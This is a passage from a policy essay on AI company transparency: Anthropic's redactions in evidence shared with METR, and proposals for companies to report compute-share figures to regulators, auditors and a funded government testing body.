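Anthropic made the redactions partly for commercial reasons and partly for safety. McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster and increase the risks that worry METR, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a good argument for withholding research methods, but it also suits a company preparing to sell shares to the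 public. Outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic redacted more than it needed to.

Secrecy is more harmful than usual here because other experts who saw the same evidence might reasonably have reached a different estimate. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it.

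The Institute for Progress thinks the commercial risks of disclosure are manageable. It argues that leading US and Chinese companies probably already know most of the general science, so publishing it would have little effect on competition between them. It makes an exception for new breakthroughs, especially those that foreign competitors don't have. OpenAI acknowledged that its perplexity figures would give rivals a clearer picture of its position, but published them because it considered shared safety measures more urgent.

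Competitors would learn less from a company's compute shares than from its training methods. A competitor who learns that a company uses 60% of its compute for capability research still doesn't know how to train a better model. More detailed or frequent reports would be more useful to rivals. If reinforcement learning's share doubled, they could guess where the company expected its next gains, and a report every two weeks might reveal when a large training run had begun. Even broad shares can expose costs. If outsiders knew that a company spent $1 billion a month on computing and used 25% of its compute to serve customers, they could estimate that serving them cost $250 million a month.

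These risks seem small enough for companies to publish broad shares every few months and give the exact hours and finer categories only to auditors and the government. Dean and Larsen would first put the reports in the safety frameworks that California requires, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel with real penalties for false statements. Investors would then rely on the same figures as regulators.

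Confidential reports are useful only if someone in government can interpret them. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The institute has previously recommended that the center have a staff of 184. It would place some of those staff inside the leading companies, where they could see how a project worked before deciding whether the company had labelled it correctly.
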